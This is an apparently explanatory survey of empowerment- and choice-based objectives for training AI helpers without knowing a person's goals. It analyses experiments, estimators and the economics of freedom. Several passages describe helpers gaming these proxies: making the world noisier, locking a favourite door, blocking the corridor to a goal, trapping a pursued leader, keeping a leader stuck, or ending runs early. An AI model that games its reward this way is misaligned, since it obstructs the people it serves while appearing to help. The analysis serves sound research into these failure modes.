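In a deterministic world, a leader that always takes the same action in each state has an entropic choice and an immediate choice of 0 and a discrete choice of 1, however many other options it has. *Active Inference* (2026) describes an agent looking for cheese that may be on its left or right. The agent can raise its potential empowerment from 1 bit to 1.58 bits by looking at a cue first. But an agent that loves cheese "would always have 0 empowerment" if the measure reflected what its preferences lead it to do.

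The score can also fall because the leader learns. Someone new to the house might try all four places, and a month later go straight to the garden every time. Their entropic choice falls to zero, although they can still reach all four places.

Even researchers who work with these measures can confuse the options an agent has with the ones it uses. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) defines effective empowerment under the agents' actual policies. It illustrates this with two agents in locked rooms, and states that the one with a key scores higher even if it doesn't choose to leave. That is true of empowerment, but a key the agent never uses adds nothing to effective empowerment as the paper defines it.

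Yang and colleagues use another calculation in their experiments. The simulated people follow a route planner, so scores based on their actual policies would often be zero. To estimate a person's score, the researchers instead try each possible first action equally often, let everyone move at random for the remaining two steps, and measure how much the first action reveals about the person's final position. The result doesn't depend on the person's habits, but the calculation still requires a list of actions and a simulator.

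There is also an argument for measuring what people do. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) uses effective empowerment partly because a helper has only samples of people's current behaviour, and partly because the measure concentrates on the states people want to reach instead of all states. The prisoner with ten light switches has 10 bits of optionality, but their entropic choice is zero if they never touch the switches. A measure that ignores unused options is less easily inflated by useless ones. However, it can't distinguish an option that someone doesn't want from one they are keeping for an emergency, such as a fire exit.

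### Randomness that looks like choice

Rearranging the equation for mutual information shows what else entropic choice includes:

entropic choice = effective empowerment + H(S | A)

The last term is the uncertainty that remains once the leader's actions are known, and it comes from the world. With the lever that leads to one of eight rooms at random, all 3 bits of entropic choice come from this term.

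A helper could therefore raise the leader's score by making the world less reliable. Suppose the leader leaves the lamp on nine times in ten. If the helper loosens the wire so that the lamp does the opposite of what the leader chose one time in ten, the lamp will be on 82% of the time. The leader's entropic choice will rise from 0.47 to 0.68 bits, but the leader's effective empowerment will fall from 0.47 to 0.21 bits.

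| Situation | Discrete choice | Entropic choice | Immediate choice | Effective empowerment | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four doors, used 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the time | 4 (2 bits) | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 2 |
| Four doors, always the same one used | 1 (0 bits) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Lamp with a sound wire | 2 (1 bit) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Lamp with a loose wire | 2 (1 bit) | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.53 |

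Immediate choice depends only on how the leader sets the switch, so neither the extra randomness nor the loss of control changes it when the wire comes loose. But if the helper computes immediate choice from observed changes of state, as Franzmeyer and colleagues do in small worlds, it rises to 0.68 bits, like entropic choice.

A helper that can see the leader's actions as well as their results can estimate H(S | A) and subtract it. Myers and colleagues' method requires seeing the actions, which they list as one of its main limitations because people's actions can be hard to observe. Seeing actions doesn't solve the problem of habits, because the helper still learns nothing about actions the leader never takes.

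### Assuming the leader sometimes makes worse choices

Franzmeyer and colleagues deal with fixed habits by assuming that the leader is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning it usually takes the best action but sometimes takes worse ones. In the standard formula, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the value the leader expects from the action. At β = 0 the leader chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action. They justify this assumption by arguing that policies with some randomness are more robust and often work better for agents that can't see the whole state of the world.

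Under this assumption, every action has a nonzero probability. In a deterministic world, discrete choice therefore equals the number of reachable states, and entropic choice is above zero whenever the leader can reach more than one state.

The drawback is that entropic choice now depends on how decisive the leader is. Suppose the leader values one of the four doors more than the other three, which it values equally. The table starts from the example above and changes only β.

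| Decisiveness | Chance of using the favourite door | Entropic choice |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 25% | 2 bits |
| Half the original β | 47% | 1.84 bits |
| Original β | 70% | 1.36 bits |
| Twice the original β | 94% | 0.41 bits |

The same four doors are open in every row. Doubling the differences in value between the doors has the same effect as doubling β, so a leader's entropic choice is lower when those differences are larger.

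Franzmeyer and colleagues checked their measures in a small grid world where the leader moved at random, as it would at β = 0. All three measures produced similar maps, with higher scores in open areas and the lowest in a dead end. This shows that the measures reflect the grid's layout, but the test couldn't show how they respond to a leader with strong preferences.

Discrete choice doesn't vary with β in theory, but a helper's estimate of it will. In the last row of the table, the leader uses each of the less popular doors 1.9% of the time. A helper that watches 50 departures has a 38% chance of never seeing the leader use a given one of those doors.

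A more serious problem is that the helper can raise entropic choice by removing the leader's favourite option. A Boltzmann-rational leader might use one of four doors 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If the helper locks the favourite door, the leader will use the other three equally often, and its entropic choice will rise from 1.36 bits to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Discrete choice correctly falls from 4 to 3.

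Myers and colleagues prove a result that seems more reassuring. For a Boltzmann-rational person and a sufficiently long horizon, they show that

average reward ≥ (e/β) × √(effective empowerment)

where effective empowerment is added up over time with a discount for delay. The proof assumes that the person could reach every state under some pair of policies, and it averages over goals spread evenly across all the states. It therefore doesn't protect a particular person whose favourite door the helper has locked. The guaranteed reward for a given level of effective empowerment also shrinks as β grows, so the guarantee is weakest for people who know exactly what they want.

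## Training a helper to widen another agent's options

Franzmeyer and colleagues use the leader's choice as a reward for the helper. At each step the helper receives a score C(s), which is one of their three measures of choice for the present state s. Through trial and error, it learns a policy that makes this total as large as possible on average:

C(s₀) + γC(s₁) + γ²C(s₂) + …

Here s₀ is the present state, s₁ is the next one, and so on, and γ is the helper's discount factor. The formula includes neither the leader's goal nor any reward for the helper's own comfort or effort. The experiments, from 2021 and 2022, provide early evidence on whether such a helper is useful to the leader. They used artificial agents as leaders in small simulated worlds.

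### Training the leader first

Franzmeyer and colleagues train the leader on its own task, freeze its policy, and then train the helper. Freezing the leader makes it part of the helper's environment, so the helper faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem. It also keeps the score stable, because a leader that was still learning would usually become more decisive, which would lower its entropic and immediate choice.

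The disadvantage is that a frozen leader can't learn to use what the helper offers. If it never went through a door in training, it may not act sensibly on the other side. It also can't learn to avoid a helper that gets in its way. Yang and colleagues also hold their simulated people's policies fixed, and acknowledge that real people may adapt.

### Opening a door

The horizon n, which is part of C, sets how many steps of the leader's future count towards each score. The discount factor γ sets how much weight the helper gives to the leader's later scores. Franzmeyer and colleagues tried horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps with discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7. The present score carries 90% of the total weight at γ = 0.1 and 30% at γ = 0.7, where scores five or more steps away still carry 17%.

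In the Door scenario, a closed door separates the leader from the rest of a small grid, and only the helper can open it. The helper learned to open the door when horizons were longer and discount factors were higher.

The horizon matters because it determines how close the leader must be to an open door for the door to add to its score. With a horizon of one step, the leader must be right beside the door, but with a horizon of 12 it can be much further away. The discount factor matters because the benefit may come late. Suppose the helper needs three steps to get into position. The estimate of choice assumes that the helper stays where it is for the whole horizon, so the leader's score doesn't rise until the helper arrives. The helper multiplies that later gain by 0.7³ = 0.343 with a discount factor of 0.7, but by only 0.1³ = 0.001 with a discount factor of 0.1.

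A perfect maximiser would still open the door if the gain were a thousandth as large, as long as no other action was better. But a helper that learns from experience has errors in its estimates, which can easily hide a difference that small.

### Blocking the way to the goal

The Dead End scenario shows how the same objective can harm the leader. The leader's goal lies in a narrow corridor. With a short horizon and a high discount factor, the helper learned to block the corridor and keep the leader from its goal.

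A simplified version shows where this comes from. Suppose a corridor three cells long leads off the middle of one side of a five-by-five hall. The leader is in the hall, right beside the entrance to the corridor, and its goal is in the corridor's last cell. It can move in four directions or stay put. The helper can either stand in the first cell of the corridor or step aside into an alcove that the leader never uses.

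With a horizon of one step, a leader with a clear path has five cells within reach. If it walks to its goal, that number falls to three in each of the first two corridor cells and to two in the last, where it stays. If the helper blocks the corridor, the leader keeps waiting at the entrance with four cells within reach. The two totals are:

- Blocked: 4 + 4γ + 4γ² + 4γ³ + …
- Clear: 5 + 3γ + 3γ² + 2γ³ + 2γ⁴ + …

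Blocking leaves the leader with one fewer option now but one or two more at every later step. The helper steps aside when the discount factor γ is 0.1, because the immediate loss outweighs the later gains, and blocks when γ is 0.7, because the gains outweigh the loss. The switch happens at about γ = 0.45.

| Horizon | Discount factor | Total if the helper blocks | Total if it steps aside | What the helper does |
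|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 4.4 | 5.3 | Steps aside |
| 1 | 0.7 | 13.3 | 10.9 | Blocks |
| 3 | 0.1 | 15.6 | 18.3 | Steps aside |
| 3 | 0.7 | 46.7 | 33.4 | Blocks |
| 12 | 0.1 | 27.8 | 31.1 | Steps aside |
| 12 | 0.7 | 83.3 | 93.3 | Steps aside |

These figures are for the simplified version, and the horizon at which blocking stops being worthwhile depends on the layout. Scoring in bits instead of raw counts changes the totals but not the helper's decision in any row.

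At a horizon of 12, the leader can reach all 28 cells from anywhere, including the far end of the corridor, so walking to its goal doesn't reduce its options. Blocking the corridor cuts off three cells and leaves the leader with 25. The helper goes wrong when it weights the leader's later scores heavily but computes each one over only a few steps. It then treats a short visit to a narrow place as a lasting loss of freedom.

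A longer horizon helps here only because the leader can come back. Suppose the last cell has a one-way door, so the leader has to stay there once it reaches its goal. From then on, the leader can reach only one cell, whatever the horizon. With a horizon of 12 and γ = 0.7, stepping aside is worth 62.5 and blocking is still worth 83.3, so the helper blocks. Many things people want are commitments of this kind, and a helper with this objective has a reason to obstruct them.

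A leader's total can therefore rise while its chances of success fall to zero. Readers of a report that a helper "increased choice" also need to check whether the leader reached its goals more often.

### The comparison with AvE

Franzmeyer and colleagues ran AvE, an earlier helper by Du and colleagues, in both scenarios over a range of horizons. It opened the door only at horizons of 2 to 5 steps and left the leader's path clear only at horizons of 1 and 2, so only a horizon of 2 worked in both.

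That is a serious practical weakness, because someone who doesn't know the leader's goal can't easily tell which horizon is right. Franzmeyer's helper is also sensitive to its settings, as the blocked corridor shows, but in the Door scenario it had no such upper limit on the horizon and did better with longer ones.

AvE had done well in its designers' own grid world, where a simulated person headed straight for a goal among blocks too heavy for them to move. The helper could push any block into a free neighbouring space. In two sets of trials, the person succeeded every time when the helper used empowerment, and 99% and 100% of the time when it used an approximation that needed less computation.

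*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* later tested AvE in the same kind of world. On the easiest task, AvE learned faster than a newer empowerment method and eventually earned about as much reward. On tasks of moderate and high complexity, it did worse than a helper that acted at random.

Researchers proposing a competing method ran each of the unfavourable comparisons, and they had more reason to tune their own method than AvE. But the failures appear in two separate studies, and a helper that does worse than random is getting in the way. Together with the blocked corridor, these failures suggest that success in one small grid is weak evidence of success in another.

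### Gathering apples together

The two larger games used only immediate choice, the entropy of the leader's next action. In the foraging game, two agents gather apples on a grid, and the leader depends on its partner's cooperation to collect them. Franzmeyer and colleagues compared how the leader fared with different partners:

| Partner | Leader's immediate choice | Leader's normalised reward |
|---|---|---|
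| Acts at random | 19.1% | 4.0% |
| Cooperates | 55.3% | 94.3% |

With a cooperative partner, the leader's immediate choice was almost three times as high and its reward more than twenty times as high. A helper that sees only choice relies on the two rising together, as they do in this game.

Good help could just as well have lowered the score, because a leader that knows exactly where it is going has low entropy. The score probably rose because of how this leader behaves without help. It stands next to an apple and keeps trying to pick it up, so its next action is easy to predict. If it chooses "pick up" with probability 0.95 and each of five other actions with probability 0.01, its immediate choice is only 0.40 bits. Once a partner helps it collect the apple, it may have two equally good directions to go in next. If it chooses each of those with probability 0.45 and each of the other four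 actions with probability 0.025, its immediate choice is 1.57 bits.

If this explanation is right, the result depends on how the leader acts when it is stuck. A leader that tried everything at random when stuck would have its *highest* immediate choice when it most needed help, so a helper rewarded for immediate choice could learn to keep it stuck.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also compared their helpers with supervised ones, which they trained explicitly to cooperate. They conclude that, across their environments, the unsupervised helpers could perform about as well as the supervised ones and sometimes outperformed them. The comparison is demanding because supervised training requires information about what counts as success for the leader, while training a helper to widen the leader's options does not.

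### Protecting a leader from pursuers

In Tag, adversaries chase the leader, and the helpers are supposed to protect it, though they are not told to. Franzmeyer and colleagues judge the helpers by how often the adversaries catch the leader. This is a better test than the choice score alone because the helpers' reward does not include the number of catches.

In this game, a leader with more immediate choice is plausibly safer. A leader with a pursuer close behind has one good direction to run, so its next move is predictable. If the helpers hold the pursuer off, several directions become about equally good, and the entropy of the leader's next move rises. The helpers therefore have a reason to put themselves between the leader and its pursuers.

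The same measure is also high when the leader has no hope. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational leader, which sometimes makes worse choices, can run in four directions:

| Leader's situation | Probabilities of the four directions | Immediate choice |
|---|---|---|
| One escape route | 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 1.36 bits |
| No pursuers nearby | 25% each | 2 bits |
| Surrounded, with capture equally likely in every direction | 25% each | 2 bits |

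A helper would raise the leader's immediate choice from 1.36 to 2 bits by closing the last escape route, exactly as it would by driving the pursuers away. The two outcomes differ only in what the leader can do afterwards, so the helper has to learn the difference from later scores. An experiment can distinguish rescue from entrapment by counting catches, but not by reporting immediate choice alone.

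Tag also sharply divides the leader, whom the helpers serve, from the adversaries, whose interests the helpers ignore. Yang and colleagues object that earlier work of this kind leaves out harm to bystanders, because it either studied one helper with one user or treated everyone else as an enemy.

Neither foraging nor Tag tests the count of reachable states, because both use immediate choice, which looks only one action ahead. In both games the helper's score also came directly from the leader's policy, not from observation. That policy gives the probability of every action in every situation, including situations the leader has never been in. A helper that had the policy and also knew where the actions led could often work out what the leader was trying to do. The results therefore show that a helper can help without being told the goal, but not that it could do so using only what an outsider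 could see.

### Sharing resources

A smaller experiment on sharing resources did use discrete choice, the number of states the leader may reach. Franzmeyer and colleagues report these failure rates:

| Helper | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0.336 |
| Trained with supervision | 0.081 |
| Maximises discrete choice, horizon of 3 | 0.071 |

Maximising the count of states led to 79% fewer failures than acting at random, and supervised training led to 76% fewer. This comparison with supervised training is more relevant to optionality than the others, because the helper's reward was a count of states.

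The helper beats random behaviour by a wide margin but supervised training by only 0.010. It is safer to call the count about as good an objective as supervised training, because a lead that small doesn't establish that it is better unless the experiment was very long. If each rate is a simple proportion of independent trials, each helper would need about 5,600 trials for a difference of that size to reach two standard errors.

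The result also covers only one horizon. In the simplified corridor, a helper maximising the count at a horizon of 3 stepped aside with one discount factor and blocked the way with the other, so a good result at one setting is weak evidence about others.

### Later helpers

Researchers have since trained such helpers with other measures and in other settings. Ellis and colleagues, for instance, moved from grids to programming by training a coding assistant.

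*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) contains the closest successor to the Door scenario. A simulated robot shares a grid world with a person whose goal it doesn't know. It fetches a key, unlocks a door, and then moves out of the person's way.

The robot's objective has the same form as Franzmeyer's, a discounted sum of scores for how well placed the person is at each moment, but the scores are calculated differently. Heitzig and Potham take the person's chance of achieving each of many possible goals, raise it to a power greater than 1 so that reliable options count for more, and add up the results. They also have the robot choose its actions with some randomness, instead of always taking the one with the highest total, to reduce the risk of optimizing an imperfect measure too hard. In the corridor with γ = 0.7 and a horizon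 of one step, the best-scoring action is to stand in the leader's way. A robot that chose partly at random would sometimes step aside, but it would still block more often than not as long as blocking scored higher.

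## Estimating options when states are too many to list

The grids and games in the earlier examples had few enough states to list, but most real settings have far too many, so researchers estimate the score. Each method of estimating it measures something slightly different from the number of reachable states.

### Why listing fails

The table of probabilities for a noisy world soon becomes too large as the horizon grows. The number of states can also become unmanageable, because every movable object multiplies it. Twenty lamps have over a million possible settings. A black-and-white camera with 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible images, or about 10¹²⁰.

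Continuous quantities make counting even harder. A person who can stop anywhere along a ten-metre path can reach infinitely many positions, and so can a person with a one-metre path, so a plain count is the same for both.

Dividing the path into sections and counting those introduces errors. If a modeller rounds positions to the nearest metre, and a person can shuffle up to 20 centimetres either way, then at the 1.5-metre mark the person can reach positions that round to 1 or 2, and scores 1 bit. At the 2-metre mark, every position within reach rounds to 2, so the person scores zero. The path is the same in both places, so the difference comes entirely from the rounding.

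### How noise makes outcomes countable

Real sensors blur what they measure, and two positions that differ by much less than the blur are effectively one outcome. If the noise follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) and the agent's effort is limited, the capacity is

½ log₂ (1 + signal-to-noise ratio)

The ratio is the variance that the agent's actions can produce in the sensor reading, divided by the variance of the noise. If the ratio is 15, the total variance of the readings is 16 times that of the noise, so they spread over a range four times as wide as the noise alone. This gives 4 distinguishable outcomes, or ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits.

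As with the faulty lamp, capacity applies to long messages with plenty of redundancy. At this ratio, a single signal sent using four equally spaced positions would be misread about 6% of the time.

The modeller's assumptions about noise and effort largely determine the score. Halving the typical size of the noise raises the ratio from 15 to 60, and the number of outcomes from 4 to 7.8. With no noise, or no limit on effort, the capacity is infinite. Two continuous scores are therefore comparable only if they are calculated with the same assumptions about noise and effort.

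### Dividing effort between several directions

Most systems respond in several independent directions, and each contributes ½ log₂ (1 + ratio) to the total. *Water-filling* finds the best way to divide a fixed amount of effort between them. It puts effort into the most responsive direction until a little more would add just as much in the next one, then increases effort in both together, and brings in further directions the same way.

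Suppose one unit of effort produces a ratio of 1 in the first direction and ¼ in the second. With three units or fewer, it is best to put all the effort into the first direction. With nine units, the best division is six in the first and three in the second, which gives 1.81 bits. Splitting the effort equally would give 1.77 bits, and putting it all into the first direction would give 1.66.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to agents that get in each other's way. It calculates how the system would move if no agent acted, and approximates the effect of a small push as proportional to the push's size. Each agent treats the other agents' pushes as extra noise and divides its effort by water-filling. The calculation repeats for each agent in turn until no agent's best division changes. The formulas use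 natural logarithms, so multiplying the scores by 1.44 converts them to bits.

In one simulation, an elastic cord joins the tips of two motorised pendulums. If each maximises its own empowerment and one is much stronger, the stronger one tends to stand upright and hold the weaker one down. If the right pendulum instead maximises the left one's empowerment, the left one can stand up in many cases where it couldn't alone.

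When 100 agents in a simulated flock served one chosen leader, the leader's empowerment rose, but the others lined up with one another and gave up their own freedom of direction. In a flock of 125 where each agent served itself, the agents split into two streams heading in opposite directions.

This approximation tracks the number of outcomes that small pushes can produce and a sensor can tell apart. It can miss options that appear suddenly as pushes get stronger. If a door opens only when someone pushes it hard, the rooms beyond add nothing to the score. Simulating a few large pushes would reveal the mistake. Karl and colleagues also use Gaussian formulas, with neural networks to predict the results of actions, but they tested their method only on a pendulum.

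### Guessing the action from the outcome

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the table of probabilities by training a neural network to guess what the agent did. The network sees where the agent started and where it ended up, and gives a probability q to each sequence of actions that might have led there. Then

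I(A; S) ≥ H(A) + average of log₂ q(A | S)

where H(A) is the entropy of the agent's choice of sequence. The right-hand side is a *variational lower bound*, which means that a better guesser raises it towards the true mutual information but can't push it past.

Suppose each of four doors leads to a different room, and an agent picks one of the doors with equal probability, so H(A) is 2 bits. An untrained network that gives every door a probability of ¼ has a score of 2 − 2 = 0 bits. The score rises to 1 bit once the network gives the correct door a probability of ½, and to 2 bits once it is always certain and correct, even though the agent's options haven't changed.

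The method alternates between improving the guesser and making the agent choose sequences that are easier to identify. Mohamed and Rezende show that in a deterministic world, this reduces to counting reachable states. The best mix of sequences gives each one a probability inversely proportional to the number of sequences that end in the same state, so all reachable states are equally likely.

The computation needed for an exact calculation grows exponentially with the horizon, while the computation needed for this estimate grows in proportion to it. Mohamed and Rezende compared the two in grid worlds with at most 400 states, using images as input and a horizon of five steps. The estimated and exact scores were highest in the same places. In a world of two rooms, the correlation between them was 1.00, and R², another measure of fit, was 0.90. Both numbers could result if the estimates had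 the right pattern but were slightly shifted or stretched, which matters when converting a score back into a number of states.

They also tried worlds too large to check the scores exactly. In one, lava slowly filled a maze, and the agent survived by walling itself off with bricks. Its survival shows that the scores were useful for choosing actions, but not that they were accurate.

Of the estimators for large worlds, this one stays closest to the number of reachable states. It usually scores too low when outcomes are hard to interpret or the network has had little training. If a score rises during training, the modeller should check whether the agent gained options or the network got better at guessing. The bound holds only for the quantity in the formula. To save time, Mohamed and Rezende train another network to predict the score directly from the state, and its predictions can be too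 high or too low.

### Measuring how far apart the end states are

Du and colleagues needed a score they could compute while a person was using their system. In their grid world they could count different end states, but they point out that this count is meaningless when states are continuous. For continuous worlds, their AvE method simulates random actions and uses the variance of the end states as the score. They say this substitute assumes that noise is the same everywhere and small compared with the effects of actions.

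Variance measures how far apart the end states are, not how many there are. In the table below, an agent acting at random is equally likely to end up at any of the listed positions on a line.

| Where the agent can end up | States | Empowerment | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At −10 or 10, as it chooses | 2 | 1 bit | 100 |
| At any whole number from −10 to 10, as it chooses | 21 | 4.39 bits | 36.7 |
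| At a random whole number from −10 to 10, whatever it does | 21 | 0 bits | 36.7 |

The agent with two options has the highest variance, and the agent with no control has the same variance as the one with 21 options. Changing the units from metres to centimetres would also multiply every variance by 10,000. A modeller can look for these errors by plotting the end states and checking whether the variance remains when the agent repeats the same actions.

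Variance can still be a good enough substitute to help. For a pendulum, it was highest at the upright position, as empowerment is known to be. In the grid world, a person trapped in a corner took 8.8 steps on average to reach their goal when the helper used variance, compared with 5.2 when it counted states. Du and colleagues then tested variance with people playing Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The assistant learned to steady the craft without knowing where the player wanted to land, and players succeeded more often.

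### Matching actions with their futures

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses *contrastive* learning to estimate options without a simulator or a list of states. A network learns to tell real pairs of situations and later states from mismatched ones. It receives a batch of situations, each with the actions taken, and a set of later states. It turns each item into a list of numbers, and training adjusts these lists until those for situations match those for the states that actually followed.

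The researchers train one set of matches that includes the person's action and another that leaves it out. Subtracting the second score from the first gives, up to a constant,

log [P(future | state, person's action) / P(future | state)]

Suppose a person steps left or right with equal probability. Stepping right leads to the garden nine times in ten and to the kitchen otherwise, while stepping left leads to the kitchen nine times in ten and to the garden otherwise. If they step right and reach the garden, the value is log₂ (0.9 ÷ 0.5) = 0.85 bits. If they step right and reach the kitchen, it is log₂ (0.1 ÷ 0.5) = −2.32 bits. The weighted average, 0.53 bits, is the mutual information between the person's step and where they end up.

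The constant is unknown, so the score could be too high or too low by the same amount everywhere. Myers and colleagues note that this doesn't change which behaviour is best for the helper. That is true if every run lasts equally long, but if the constant made every step's score negative, a helper that could end a run early would have a reason to end it.

They tested the helper in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate people played the human cook. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens.

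| Kitchen | Contrastive helper | Helper that infers the person's reward | AvE | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The contrastive helper did best in all three. In one run, it waited for the human to put an onion into an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. In the cramped room, the other two trained helpers did worse than the random one, so acting on a poor estimate of what someone wants or can do may be worse than acting without one.

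This estimator measures effective empowerment, so it tracks the number of reachable states only if the person uses all of them about equally. Because the constant is unknown, nobody can convert a single score into a number of states. A negative average indicates an error, because true mutual information is never below zero. Myers and colleagues also warn that a helper that can restrict what it observes might raise its own reward that way, a problem that might not be visible in the score.

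### Scoring language-model agents

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) apply the contrastive method to programs that read text and respond with commands. They hope to measure an agent's general ability without designing tasks for it, and to notice when an agent gains more control than its operators intended.

When states are described in text, it is hard to decide what counts as one state. "The agent is at x=2, y=1" and "the agent stands at x, y = 2, 1" describe the same situation, but a program that counts distinct texts treats them as two. Song and colleagues' method, EELMA, first passes each text through an existing language model that gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. A small network then compresses the result to 32 numbers, which the contrastive method uses to estimate empowerment.

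The researchers tested EELMA in two games small enough to calculate effective empowerment directly from recorded runs. These were a five-by-five grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, with 81 arrangements. EELMA's estimates closely matched the direct calculation. When the researchers reworded the descriptions at random, the direct calculation's typical error was 0.30 bits in the grid and 0.44 bits in the puzzle, while EELMA's was 0.05 and 0.13 bits.

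In both games, agents with higher scores tended to earn more reward. When agents had to act without first reasoning in writing, their scores fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle. The rules and available moves were the same, so the drops reflect how the agents used their options rather than how many they had.

The evidence from more realistic settings is thinner. Song and colleagues tested three OpenAI models, since superseded, in four simulated websites from a benchmark called WebArena. In three of the sites, the correlation between the score and the reward, which shrinks with every extra step, was between 0.83 and 0.94. In the fourth, a shopping site, there was no clear relationship. Each correlation rests on only three models, and with three points, even a coefficient of 0.94 would arise by chance about a fifth of the time. These are the figures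 for the site modelled on Reddit, one of the three with a high correlation:

| Model | Tasks completed | Reward, discounted for delay | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.2% | 0.054 | 0.71 bits |
| o3 | 17.1% | 0.032 | 0.39 bits |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.7% | 0.015 | 0.42 bits |

The model that completed the most tasks had the lowest score. The scores measure how much information a single action, chosen as the agent usually chooses, gives about a later page. They are far too small to be counts of reachable pages, since 0.71 bits corresponds to 1.6 outcomes.

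In one test, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could use a shop's control panel. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing correct details scored 0.365 bits on average, and typing incorrect ones scored −0.127. The true value can't be negative, so the estimates for incorrect attempts must be off by at least 0.127 bits on average. The difference of about half a bit is more reliable than either number because a constant error would cancel out. It suggests that a monitor wouldn't need a list of forbidden actions to notice an agent gaining access.

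Song and colleagues acknowledge that having more options doesn't always mean having more power, since one good job offer can be worth more in a negotiation than several bad ones. Their score also leaves out indirect power, such as influence over what other people believe and do.

### Training assistants to leave choices to people

The coding assistant that Ellis and colleagues trained uses the simplest estimate, which is how surprising the programmer's next text is. During training, a language model goes through an existing program and finds the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold. The assistant learns to suggest that much and then stop. If each fragment of text had a 90% chance of being right, a threshold of 80% would allow two fragments, and one of 6.25% would allow 26.

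The language model Gemma-3-27B generated the training programs by attempting 4,138 competition problems. The same model then simulated the programmer in a test on 554 new problems. The simulated programmer's success rate was on average 192% higher with the new assistant than with one trained by ordinary imitation. However, its next words were probably unusually easy to predict because the same model had generated the training data.

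A study with 18 people is a better guide. Each person tried the new assistant and an untrained version of the same model, without knowing which was which. The untrained version's suggestions had a length limit.

| | Trained assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
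| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

People clearly preferred the trained assistant, but it is less clear why. Its suggestions were about half as long, and Ellis and colleagues suspect that people accept short suggestions more readily, so an assistant that was merely brief might have gained some of the same benefit. Judging by the averages, each person accepted about 17 of the trained assistant's suggestions and 21 of the other's, so the trained assistant helped less often but interrupted much less.

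This method doesn't track the number of programs a person could go on to write, because it never examines later states. A variable name can be hard to predict without mattering, so the assistant may stop unnecessarily. A more serious error can occur when a conventional line is easy to predict but has important consequences. The assistant will write it, and the person may accept it without noticing that there was a decision to make. Counting how often people later undo accepted text would reveal some of these cases, but not the ones that nobody notices.

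Other researchers assess assistants' behaviour directly. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests, among other things, whether an assistant helps a student work through a problem without giving away the answer, and relates this to technical empowerment without estimating it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers to examine preference models, which score possible replies during an assistant's training. It argues that if these models mostly learn what satisfies users at the time, ordinary training may not reliably protect people's longer-term empowerment. It calls for preference models that include empowerment as a training signal. The paper uses "empowerment" in the everyday sense, which none of the estimators above measures.

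## Options that nobody wants, and counting attainable goals

Even an exact count of reachable states would include states that nobody wants, such as most settings of the prisoner's ten light switches. Economists were arguing about this problem in 1990. It is more serious for researchers who now design helpers, because a helper can create worthless options on purpose. These researchers propose counting the goals a person can attain instead of the states the person can reach.

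### Three dreadful options and three fine ones

Pattanaik and Xu proved that three simple conditions force a ranking by number of options, and the journal invited Amartya Sen to reply in the same issue. In *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice* (1990), Sen objects that counting ranks three dreadful options equal to three fine ones. If one person can work as a teacher, a nurse or a carpenter, and another can work only in one of three mines where most workers die young, anyone who ranks by number must call them equally free.

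Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, traces the problem to the condition that any two single options offer equal freedom. He weakens the other two conditions until hardly anyone could object to them: adding an option never reduces freedom, and adding the same option to two sets never reverses their order. Every ranking that meets all three conditions is based on the number of options up to some limit. With a limit of five, for example, a set of fifty options ties with a set of five. None of these rankings depends on the quality of the options. Foster thinks this is defensible for an observer who knows nothing about the options, but an observer who knows the person's preferences would have to justify ignoring them.

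Most people seem to count options when they judge freedom. Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025), in *Freedom counts*, asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare the hospitals open to two patients under different insurance plans. In one of the 15 comparisons, the first patient could choose among three hospitals, none rated above 72% for staff or comfort. The second had only one hospital, rated 81% for staff and 92% for comfort. Across the comparisons, when asked who had more freedom of choice, the large majority answered as if they were counting hospitals. When asked who had the better plan, more people fitted rules based on hospital quality, although they didn't all follow the same rule.

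Participants still cared about extra options. More than 80% of them at least once preferred the plan with more freedom even though its best hospital was no better. Counting options therefore remains a reasonable account of how people use the word "freedom", despite Sen's objection. The objection is stronger against using the count as a helper's goal, because a helper is supposed to leave people better off.

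### A million ways to suffer

*Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment*, the sprint submission that named optionality, illustrates the objection with a case that a helper could exploit. In its extreme example, a person receives a million new ways to make themselves suffer. If that person is the key holder, their count rises from 4 to 1,000,004, or from 2 bits to 19.9, but they are no better off.

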